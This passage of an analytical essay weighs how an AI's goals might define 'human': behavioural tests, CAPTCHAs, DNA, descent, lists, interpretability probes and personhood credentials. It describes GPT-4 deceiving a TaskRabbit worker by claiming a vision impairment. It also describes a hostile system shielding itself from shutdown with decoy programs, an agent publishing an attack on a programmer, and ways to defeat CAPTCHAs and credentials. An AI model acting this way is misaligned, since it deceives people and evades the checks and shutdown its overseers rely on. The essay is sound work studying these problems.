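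Another proposal is to test the body as well. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad arranges possible tests in a hierarchy. The table lists his levels, with an example of what could pass at each.

| Level | What must match a human | What could pass |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess | A specialized program |
| T2 | Everything a pen pal can do with words | A language system without a body |
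| T3 | Everything a person can do with words and a body | A sufficiently capable robot |
| T4 | The internal workings as well, at a fine scale | Perhaps an emulation in a suitable body |
| T5 | Everything that any observation can detect | A physical duplicate |

These levels are much more demanding than the usual contests. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad insists that a candidate must have all the general capacities of a normal person, and that no normal person should be able to tell it from a person over a lifetime. So winning a five-minute game does not count as passing T2.

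T3 makes counterfeits harder to produce, because each one needs a working body and can't be copied like a file. It doesn't exclude AI in principle. Harnad recommends T3 as the goal for cognitive science, which would make little sense if no machine could reach it. Existing bodily tests cover only small parts of T3. *React to This (RTT)* (2025), which proposes a nonverbal test for AI systems with bodies, describes earlier tests based on gaze, gestures and behaviour in computer games.

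A bodily test also excludes people with paralysis unless it makes allowances for them. Harnad raises a similar difficulty when he considers how much ability to sense and move T3 should require, using the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. T4 and T5 would exclude ordinary chatbots, but only by examining their insides, so neither is a purely behavioural test.

### Slowness and error

Machines might also reveal themselves by performing too well. Turing anticipated this in a sample conversation from 1950, in which the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and receives an answer after about 30 seconds that is wrong by 100.

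An AI system can respond slowly and withhold answers it knows, so tests of human limits can miss systems whose abilities are hidden. In their three-party games, Jones and Bergen delayed every AI message according to its length and the length of the message before it. They also used the persona prompt to instruct the models not to appear to know too much.

Imitating human mistakes convincingly is harder than making random ones, since people tend to make particular kinds of error. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* suggests using keystroke records, which show pauses, corrections and changes of mind, as extra evidence that a person wrote an essay. To fake such records, a program would need a good model of how people write, but nothing prevents it from having one. Strict limits on speed would also exclude people who type or calculate unusually fast.

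### Judges that improve with the imitators

If human judges are the weak point, AI systems could replace them. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, generalises the Turing test to any two kinds of agent, A and B. A judge of kind B talks either to another B or to an A pretending to be a B. If the judge is right with probability at most ½ + ε, for some small ε, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. Mitropolsky expects judges and imitators to improve together as they learn from discussions of the test. He had no experimental results when he proposed it.

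AI models have become better judges of where a document's prose and ideas come from. Desai and colleagues tested models on a sample of 860 documents and found that GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified the source of both for 27 per cent of them, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 91 per cent. Across 61 models, this accuracy was closely correlated with general capability.

An AI judge's accuracy can approach ½ + TV/2 but never exceed it, where TV is the total variation distance between the imitator's answers and humans' answers. The judge's verdicts can also help an imitator reduce TV by showing which answers fail. If the imitator learned from better and better judges until it matched humans exactly, any judge could only guess. AI judges therefore make the test harder to pass, especially if their developers keep them secret, but an AI could still pass in principle.

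An imitator may pass a behavioural test without having a small total variation distance (TV) from humans. Mitropolsky compares indistinguishability to pseudorandomness in computer science. A generator can turn a secret 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. Because there are only 2¹²⁸ keys, it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so its TV from true randomness is almost 1. A judge with unlimited computing power could detect this by trying every key, but cryptographers believe that no practical judge could tell a good generator's output from true randomness. In the same way, a machine could differ greatly from humans in ways that no judge has the resources to find.

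### The record of CAPTCHAs

Websites have used automated tests called CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs for more than two decades. The tests ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out pictures of traffic lights, on the assumption that people find this easy and programs don't. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared the results with success rates other researchers had reported for programs.

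| Type of test | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% |
| Google's image test (reCAPTCHA) | 81% | 85% |
| A rival image test (hCaptcha) | 71–81% | 98% |

On all three tests, a stricter rule about mistakes would exclude more people than programs. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) later reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program solved every image test it was given, whereas earlier programs had solved about 70 per cent. They also found that Google's verdict depended heavily on cookies and browsing history. These record a visitor's past, so they are closer to credentials than to test answers.

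New puzzles can restore the human advantage for a while. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI agents on 20 types of puzzle that require several steps. People solved 93 per cent and the best agent solved 40 per cent. The agents dated from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what later systems can do.

A machine can also get a person to solve the puzzle. OpenAI reported that in a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. This resembles the relayed chess game, with a human supplying the moves.

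CAPTCHAs are weak evidence about behavioural tests in general, because they have to be quick, cheap and easy for a computer to mark. But unlike most behavioural tests, people have spent years trying hard to beat them, much as an optimizer would try to pass a test in its objective. Each new puzzle has made passing harder for a time, but none has kept programs out permanently.

### Current AI systems and the lists of capacities

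A functional test is based on mental capacities, so an AI system can pass it without pretending to be anyone. The table applies Warren's five traits, one of Dennett's conditions and several of Fletcher's indicators to AI systems from 2026, though some of the evidence comes from older models.

| Capacity | Evidence | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness, including pain (Warren) | No accepted test exists, and a system's own reports don't settle the matter | Unknown |
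| Reasoning about new problems (Warren) | In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes |
| Self-motivated activity (Warren) | Agents choose their own steps, but people usually set the goal | Partly |
| Communication on any topic (Warren) | Models converse on almost any subject and beat people in five-minute Turing tests | Yes |
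| Self-awareness (Warren) | Models can often predict what they will be able to recognize | Partly |
| Beliefs about others' beliefs (Dennett) | GPT-4 invented an excuse to hide what it was | Probably |
| Sense of time (Fletcher) | Models need outside information to know the date and recent events | Partly |
| Idiosyncrasy (Fletcher) | Models from different companies have recognizable styles | Partly |
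| Neocortical function (Fletcher) | Models have no cortex | No |

The evidence for self-awareness comes from Desai and colleagues, who asked Claude Opus 5.5 how well it knew various authors. It then identified the writer of 92 per cent of stories by authors it claimed to know well, but fewer than 2 per cent of texts by authors it claimed not to know at all. The model therefore has some accurate information about its own memory. This meets a modest functional definition of self-awareness, but it doesn't show that the model experiences itself as anything.

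Whether AI systems meet Fletcher's criterion of idiosyncrasy is also ambiguous. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each company's models do have a distinctive writing style. But Fletcher meant that each person has a separate identity, whereas many copies of the same model share one style.

GPT-4's excuse about poor eyesight resembles the new trick that Dennett wanted to see from the dog. The question was unexpected, and the answer worked only if the worker came to believe something false. But GPT-4 may only have learned from human text that people give such excuses in similar situations. It is useful to describe its behaviour by saying that it had beliefs about the worker's beliefs, and Dennett's notion of an intentional system requires only that such a description be useful.

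A rule requiring three of Warren's five traits would probably admit a current AI system, if partial self-awareness counts, but it would exclude a newborn. Among the capacities in the table, the newborn clearly does better only on the neocortex, which is a body part, and probably on consciousness, which nobody knows how to test in a machine. Requiring more traits would not help, just as a higher cutoff would not help with Kosoy's intelligence score, and further progress in AI can only make the problem worse.

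### Passing by default and passing on purpose

Conversation tests, unlike functional tests, can exclude capable AI systems. A chatbot usually reveals what it is, through its style or by saying so, unless told to pose as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a machine which refused to lie would fail Turing's game at once, because the interrogator could ask whether it was a machine. Jones and Bergen's judges asked this directly in 19 per cent of games.

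However, these results don't show how the models behave by default, because even the prompt without the persona told them to pass as human. They did this poorly until the persona was added.

A test that AI systems fail by default is useful where developers cooperate. If they train their systems to identify themselves when asked, a website or an AI assistant can identify most of the machines it encounters by asking one question. But this depends on the developers' choices, which someone who controls a similar model can undo. The safeguard is also missing when the definition is part of an optimizer's goal, because the optimizer will choose whichever instructions, training and persona produce the best score.

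A definition based on mental capacities such as reasoning and planning admits any system that has them, even one that says it is a machine. Making such systems more truthful therefore wouldn't exclude them.

### Three positions on admission

Some people would say that behavioural tests are right to admit capable AI systems. If a system does everything that made humans worth singling out, they see no reason to exclude it for being made of silicon. In a strong version of this argument, applied to intelligence, Mitropolsky says that we can learn about things outside ourselves only by observation, so if no observation can separate two things, they are the same for every purpose. This doesn't apply to a system that only passes one test, because some other observation may separate it from humans. Defenders of this position therefore need the system to match humans over a lifetime, or in its internal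 organization, as Chalmers requires. They must also accept that an optimizer has followed its instructions if it meets this stricter standard with machines instead of people.

Others conclude that behaviour is the wrong criterion. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) observes that the objections to the Turing test apply to any test based only on a system's external behaviour, including most intelligence tests. On this view, if a designer meant living people but the definition admits chatbots, the definition is wrong, and adding questions to the test will not fix it.

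The usual reply is that we also judge other people's minds by their behaviour, so we have no right to demand more from machines. Harnad thinks this problem of other minds will remain even after scientists build a machine that passes T3. But the reply is much weaker when the question is whether something is human, because people can observe births, bodies and genomes, whereas nobody can directly observe another person's experience. A definition that relies on such facts has a different drawback, because it must exclude emulations.

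A third position is that it may be right to admit an AI system for one purpose and wrong for another. This is why a designer might use a strict definition when deciding whose values to learn and a generous one when deciding whom to avoid harming. Designers can then treat passing a behavioural test as evidence instead of proof, and ask how likely the entity is to matter morally and how much damage a mistake would do for that purpose.

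Even a generous definition can be exploited. Suppose a defensive AI may not harm anything that passes a chat test, and shutting down a program counts as harm. A hostile system could protect itself by running 10,000 programs that pass the test on the same computers it uses. The defensive AI could not switch those computers off without breaking its rule, so its designers would have to weigh the possible interests of 10,000 programs against the safety of the people it was built to defend.

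## Adding origin, material and history to the definition

A rule that also depends on what a thing is made of or where it came from would let the defensive AI switch off those 10,000 programs, since none of them has human cells or a mother. Designers could require human DNA, birth from humans, a causal link to people alive on a particular date, or a place on a list of named individuals.

### Human DNA

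A genetic condition is easy to state in numbers. A human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. Two people typically differ at about one letter in a thousand, and a person and a chimpanzee at about 12 in a thousand where their sequences line up. A rule could require a living thing's genome to differ from a reference human genome at fewer than five letters in a thousand. Everyone alive today would pass, including newborns and coma patients, while programs, robots and chimpanzees would fail.

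Emulations would also fail this definition, and a future person whose parents had rewritten much of her genome might too. Someone who replaced her whole body with artificial parts, piece by piece, would at some point stop counting as human, even if she never felt or acted any differently.

The rule must also specify how much living material counts as one human. Cells that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient, in 1951 still grow in laboratories. An AI that maximizes the number of living things with a human genome would produce cultures like these, because a dish of cells needs far less than a person does. If the rule requires a whole body, the AI can grow bodies without working brains, which need food and oxygen but no company or schooling. If it also requires a working brain, someone has to decide how well the brain must work, the same difficulty Fletcher had with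 neocortical function.

Even a good genetic rule can fail in practice, because an examiner tests only a sample, and a robot could hand over a cheek swab from a real person.

### Birth and descent

Defining a human as someone "born to a human mother" is circular. Designers can avoid this by starting from a fixed set. Let H₀ be everyone alive on a chosen date, and let Hₙ₊₁ contain everyone in Hₙ plus every child whose genetic parents both belong to Hₙ. Something is human if it belongs to Hₙ for some n. Without a starting date, anyone applying the rule would have to trace each person's ancestors back through gradual changes of species and would never reach a first human.

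This definition admits newborns, coma patients and all later generations, but excludes emulations and clones, including the person grown from a single skin cell, a case that troubled Turing. If it also required birth from a mother's body, it would also exclude a child from an artificial womb.

An AI can't give an existing program human parents, however many resources it has. But it can arrange new births and change what those children are like. Suppose it edits each generation to need 10 per cent fewer resources than the last. If a human needs 100 units, members of the 44th generation need less than one (100 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.97). They may have tiny bodies and hardly any brain, but each has two parents who count as human under the definition.

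This would take about a thousand years with ordinary generations. It could go much faster if the AI grew eggs and sperm from embryonic cells, as biologists have already done with mice. At six months a generation, it would take 22 years.

Adding the genetic condition would limit the drift, though perhaps not enough. If five letters in a thousand can differ, 15 million changes are allowed, and a fault in a single gene can prevent a brain from developing normally.

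### A causal link to people alive on a date

A broader rule could count something as human if it derived in the right way from a person alive on the chosen date. This could admit children and also copies, such as an emulation made by scanning that person's brain. Kosoy's precursor condition also uses causal history, but uses it to identify the people who could have prevented the AI.

The definition has to specify what "in the right way" means, because chairs and chatbots also owe their existence to people. The rule might require a copy to preserve enough information about the original person's mind, but then it needs a threshold. A detailed brain scan preserves a great deal of this information, but the system that Wellyanto and colleagues built from ten years of a team member's messages also preserves some, and a low threshold would admit it.

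An optimizing AI would make copies that preserve only as much of a person as the rule requires, and it could make billions of them from one volunteer. Nobody can change afterwards whether someone was alive on 1 January 2027, but whether something new descends from that person or copies them depends on what the AI does next.

### A list of named individuals

A list of every person closes that gap. It needs about eight billion entries, and 33-bit numbers are enough to identify each person uniquely. Connecting an entry to the right person is harder. Many people share a name, and hundreds of millions have no official documents. DNA would help, but identical twins have almost the same genome, and after a bone-marrow transplant a patient's blood carries the donor's DNA. The AI has to match each entry to one particular body in its world model.

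Nothing the AI builds can join the list, so an AI that maximizes the number of listed people alive can never score more than the list's length. But the list leaves out the roughly 130 million babies born each year, and after about 120 years everyone on it will be dead.

Leaving out people born later matters more for some uses of a definition than for others. Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition starts from people alive now, and later generations can benefit if those people care about them. But a ban on harming listed people would not protect a child born a week after the list was made.

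A list also leaves an optimizer free to change the people on it. It could keep each of them alive in whatever condition uses the fewest resources and still counts as the same person. If a copy also counts as the same person, it could scan everyone, run the copies and use the resources that supported their bodies for something else. It could also alter the records so that an entry identifies a decoy.

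### Six cases

The table applies the conditions to the same six cases, with a chat test for comparison. The adult and the newborn are alive on the chosen date. The emulation is a later copy of the adult. The body belonged to a listed person whose brain has permanently stopped working, though machines keep the heart beating. The descendant is an adult born in the ordinary way a century later.

| Condition | Adult | Newborn | Emulation | Chat program | Body without a functioning brain | Future descendant |
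|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a chat test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Living body with a human genome | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless heavily edited |
| Born to a human mother | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alive on the date, or descended from people who were | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, or a detailed copy of such a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
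| On the list | Yes | Yes | Only if a copy is the same person | No | Yes | No |
| Descended or copied, with a working brain or a working copy of one | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The conditions about material and origin exclude the chat program but accept the body. A designer who cares about human minds would probably want the answers in the last row, which exclude both and admit the other four cases. A rule can therefore sort all six cases correctly, but this one still depends on the words "detailed" and "working". An AI that maximizes the number of things that pass would look for the crudest copies and the simplest brains that satisfy those words.

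### Finding the concept inside a model

Instead of writing a rule, designers could also try to connect an AI's goal to the concept it already has. A capable AI has some concept of a human, because it needs one to predict what people will do.

Researchers would first have to find the information in a neural network that distinguishes humans from non-humans. While the network processes an input, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can show the network thousands of descriptions of humans and non-humans, record h for each, and fit a simple classifier called a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant (w·h + b). If the total is positive, the probe classifies the description as human. If the probe also works on descriptions it was not fitted to, the network's state contains the information.

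But the network may not use that information, so researchers also change h along w and observe whether the network's behaviour changes. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It looks for a large set of directions so that any internal state can be approximated by combining just a few of them. Researchers then work out what each direction responds to. In 2024 Anthropic found a direction in one of its models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

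Such experiments can show that a model represents something and that the representation affects its output, but not where the concept's boundary lies in untested cases. A model might represent a human body, a fictional character and the person typing to it differently, and the examples researchers choose will determine which mixture of these the probe detects.

### Extending the concept to new cases

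Armstrong considers extending concepts beyond their training to be the centre of the alignment problem. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a concept stop occurring together. Temperature once meant how hot something felt, but the concept has since split into a quantity in physics and a sensation. "Human" could split in the same way, into a kind of organism and a kind of mind, once an emulation exists.

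In one of his examples, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them, then becomes able to change the words. As with Yudkowsky's smileys, the training data don't determine whether the AI's goal concerns the face or the caption.

Usually, far more than two rules fit the data. Armstrong describes a task in which every picture shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one. But any single curve in either digit would also separate the zeros from the ones, so hundreds of rules fit. The AI learns which differences are worth representing from further pictures, such as a zero above a one, and these need no labels. Language models have plenty of comparable material about humans, because people have written at length about ghosts, androids and brains in vats.

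Armstrong is fairly hopeful about pointing at examples. An AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, and he concedes that this interpretation fits the data best. He believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good world model would also easily find the interpretation that actual people should be happy, because it fits the videos much more simply than, say, one about the movements of Jupiter's moons. If he is right, choosing between the two interpretations is a small problem compared with getting the right one onto the AI's list of candidates.

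Some cases may have no correct answer. Armstrong thinks human rights have been relatively easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else has been clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos, where the line isn't clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the line would be less clear. He suggests drawing the boundary generously or not creating borderline beings. An optimizer that gains from borderline beings has a reason to create them.

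When several readings remain, the AI could act conservatively by seeking an outcome acceptable on all of them. Armstrong mentions adding the logarithms of the candidate values. In the earlier budget example, a human needs 100 units, a chat program needs 0.01 and the AI has a million. Suppose one candidate value is the number of humans and the other is the total number of humans and programs. Maximizing the second alone produces only programs, as before. Maximizing the sum of their logarithms splits the budget almost equally, giving about 5,000 humans and 50 million programs. The AI can't abandon humans altogether, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

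Half the budget still goes to programs, and adding more candidate definitions that non-humans can satisfy would reduce the human share further. If no candidate requires real humans, humans may get nothing. Armstrong regards this kind of combination as a placeholder and says it fails when two readings require exactly opposite things.

Maximizing a learned concept also brings back the earlier problem with extreme scores. A linear probe has no highest score, because moving the state h further in the direction w always raises it. Beyond some point, no real human produces such a state, so the AI would look for something else that does. Capping the score would again let counterfeits that take fewer resources to make score as high as humans.

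### Personhood credentials

Websites face a practical version of this problem because CAPTCHAs no longer keep programs out. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed that trusted issuers, such as governments, give people digital credentials that prove the holder is a person and reveal nothing else about them. They use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on whether an AI could be a person in the moral sense.

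The proposal relies on the claim that AI systems can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer checks something with an offline component, such as a passport, and gives each person at most one credential. When a website requests proof, the holder's device sends a zero-knowledge proof that she has a valid credential, without revealing which one. She has a different pseudonym on each site, so a site can ban her without learning her name, and two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

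Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes how this might work with the digital identity wallets that EU countries must provide by December 2026. An issuer checks the state identity record in someone's wallet and signs a batch of tokens without seeing them, and her browser spends one token each time it starts a session on a site. If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per period, the number of sessions N that she can open there is at most

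N ≤ Σ kᵢ.

Three issuers giving ten tokens each would allow 30 sessions. The limit holds only if the issuers are honest and each knows the user under a single pseudonym. The current wallet design lets people delete a pseudonym and create another, so a determined user could collect more tokens.

### What a credential certifies

A token certifies that a person has vouched for the software visiting the site. As Porcelli points out, it doesn't certify that this person is the one reading, and a publisher's equivalent badge doesn't certify that a person wrote the page. A site can't distinguish a token someone has lent to their own AI assistant from one they have rented to a stranger. People have already rented out keys from Idena, a system that gave them to anyone who passed a test held for everyone at the same time.

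Adler and colleagues expected such trade and warn of "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems. They recommend limits on accounts and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. Their main claim is that credentials would limit the scale of deception, so a swindler could still let an AI run one verified dating profile, but not a thousand.

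A credential also doesn't establish who is responsible for an AI agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. Because a company may fill that role, the link doesn't show that a human is acting. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta sees a real need for such accountability. She describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator was hard to trace.

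The best-known private issuer is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. In April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*, the company reported 18 million users with iris scans and announced work with Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign. It also offers two weaker levels of proof, one based on an official document and the other on a selfie. Adler and colleagues warned that AI can fake a selfie with a matching driving licence, so AI systems may be able to pass the weakest level, which is meant to exclude them.

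World has also begun to serve AI agents through AgentKit, which lets them operate on behalf of verified humans (Biometric Update, *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*). By October 2026, the company was offering banks proof of humanity and checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). A site that accepts one of these agents can confirm that a human is behind it, but the visitor is still a program.

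Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its data. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that Colombia had ordered World to shut down there because it paid people for scans without clearly explaining what the data were for. In November, Thailand told World to delete 1.2 million scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil and Kenya among the other countries that have banned World or taken enforcement action against it.

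Both kinds of error occur with credentials. DiResta reports that the founder of another issuer, Humanity Protocol, admitted in a leaked recording that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". Biometric checks can also exclude real people, because manual work can wear away fingerprints and some people have no eyes to scan. In India, failures of the national biometric system have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations.

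An AI that needs a credential holder's approval could pay for it. DiResta mentions RentAHuman, a service AI agents already use to hire people for tasks in the physical world.

### Combining behaviour and origin

Suppose a rule requires an entity to pass a chat test and to have been born to a human mother. A counterfeit must meet both conditions to be admitted, but the rule also excludes any person who fails either one. In the table of six cases, only the adult and the future descendant meet both. If meeting either condition were enough, all six would qualify, including the chat program and the body without a functioning brain.

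How much the stricter rule helps depends on whether the two errors are linked. If A and B are the events that a machine passes each test, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the chance that it passes the second test given that it has passed the first. In one of the earlier experiments, GPT-4 passed as human about half the time. Suppose that a check of birth records also wrongly accepts one machine in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the combined rule admits one machine in 2,000. If every machine with a forged record also converses well, it admits one in 1,000, no better than the record check alone.

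The combined rule excludes more people. The judges in that experiment rejected 34 per cent of the humans. If a random 5 per cent of all the humans fail the record check because their papers are missing, the combined rule excludes about 37 per cent.

The two tests are more likely to fail together when they rely on the same source. If one computer system stores both the chat transcripts and the birth records, an AI that controls it might alter both. Porcelli's proposal has a similar weakness, because a dishonest issuer can sign tokens for machines, and every site that trusts the issuer will admit those machines until the issuer is removed from the list.

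Even if the errors are independent in a sample of existing things, an optimizer can deliberately combine them. Neither the chat program nor the brainless body passes the combined rule alone, but a body with a chat program connected to its mouth does, because the body was born and the program can converse. If growing and maintaining the body takes 20 units, the pair takes 20.01, about a fifth of what a human needs. A rented credential works in much the same way, since a person enrols for it and a program then uses it.

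To exclude such pairs, the rule must require the answers to come from the brain that developed in that body. An examiner would have to look inside the body to check this. The rule would still reject newborns unless it required only a working brain. It would also accept a person who reads out whatever an AI tells her to say. She is human by any reasonable definition, so a better definition can't solve this problem. The designers would need some other way to find out whether her approval is her own.
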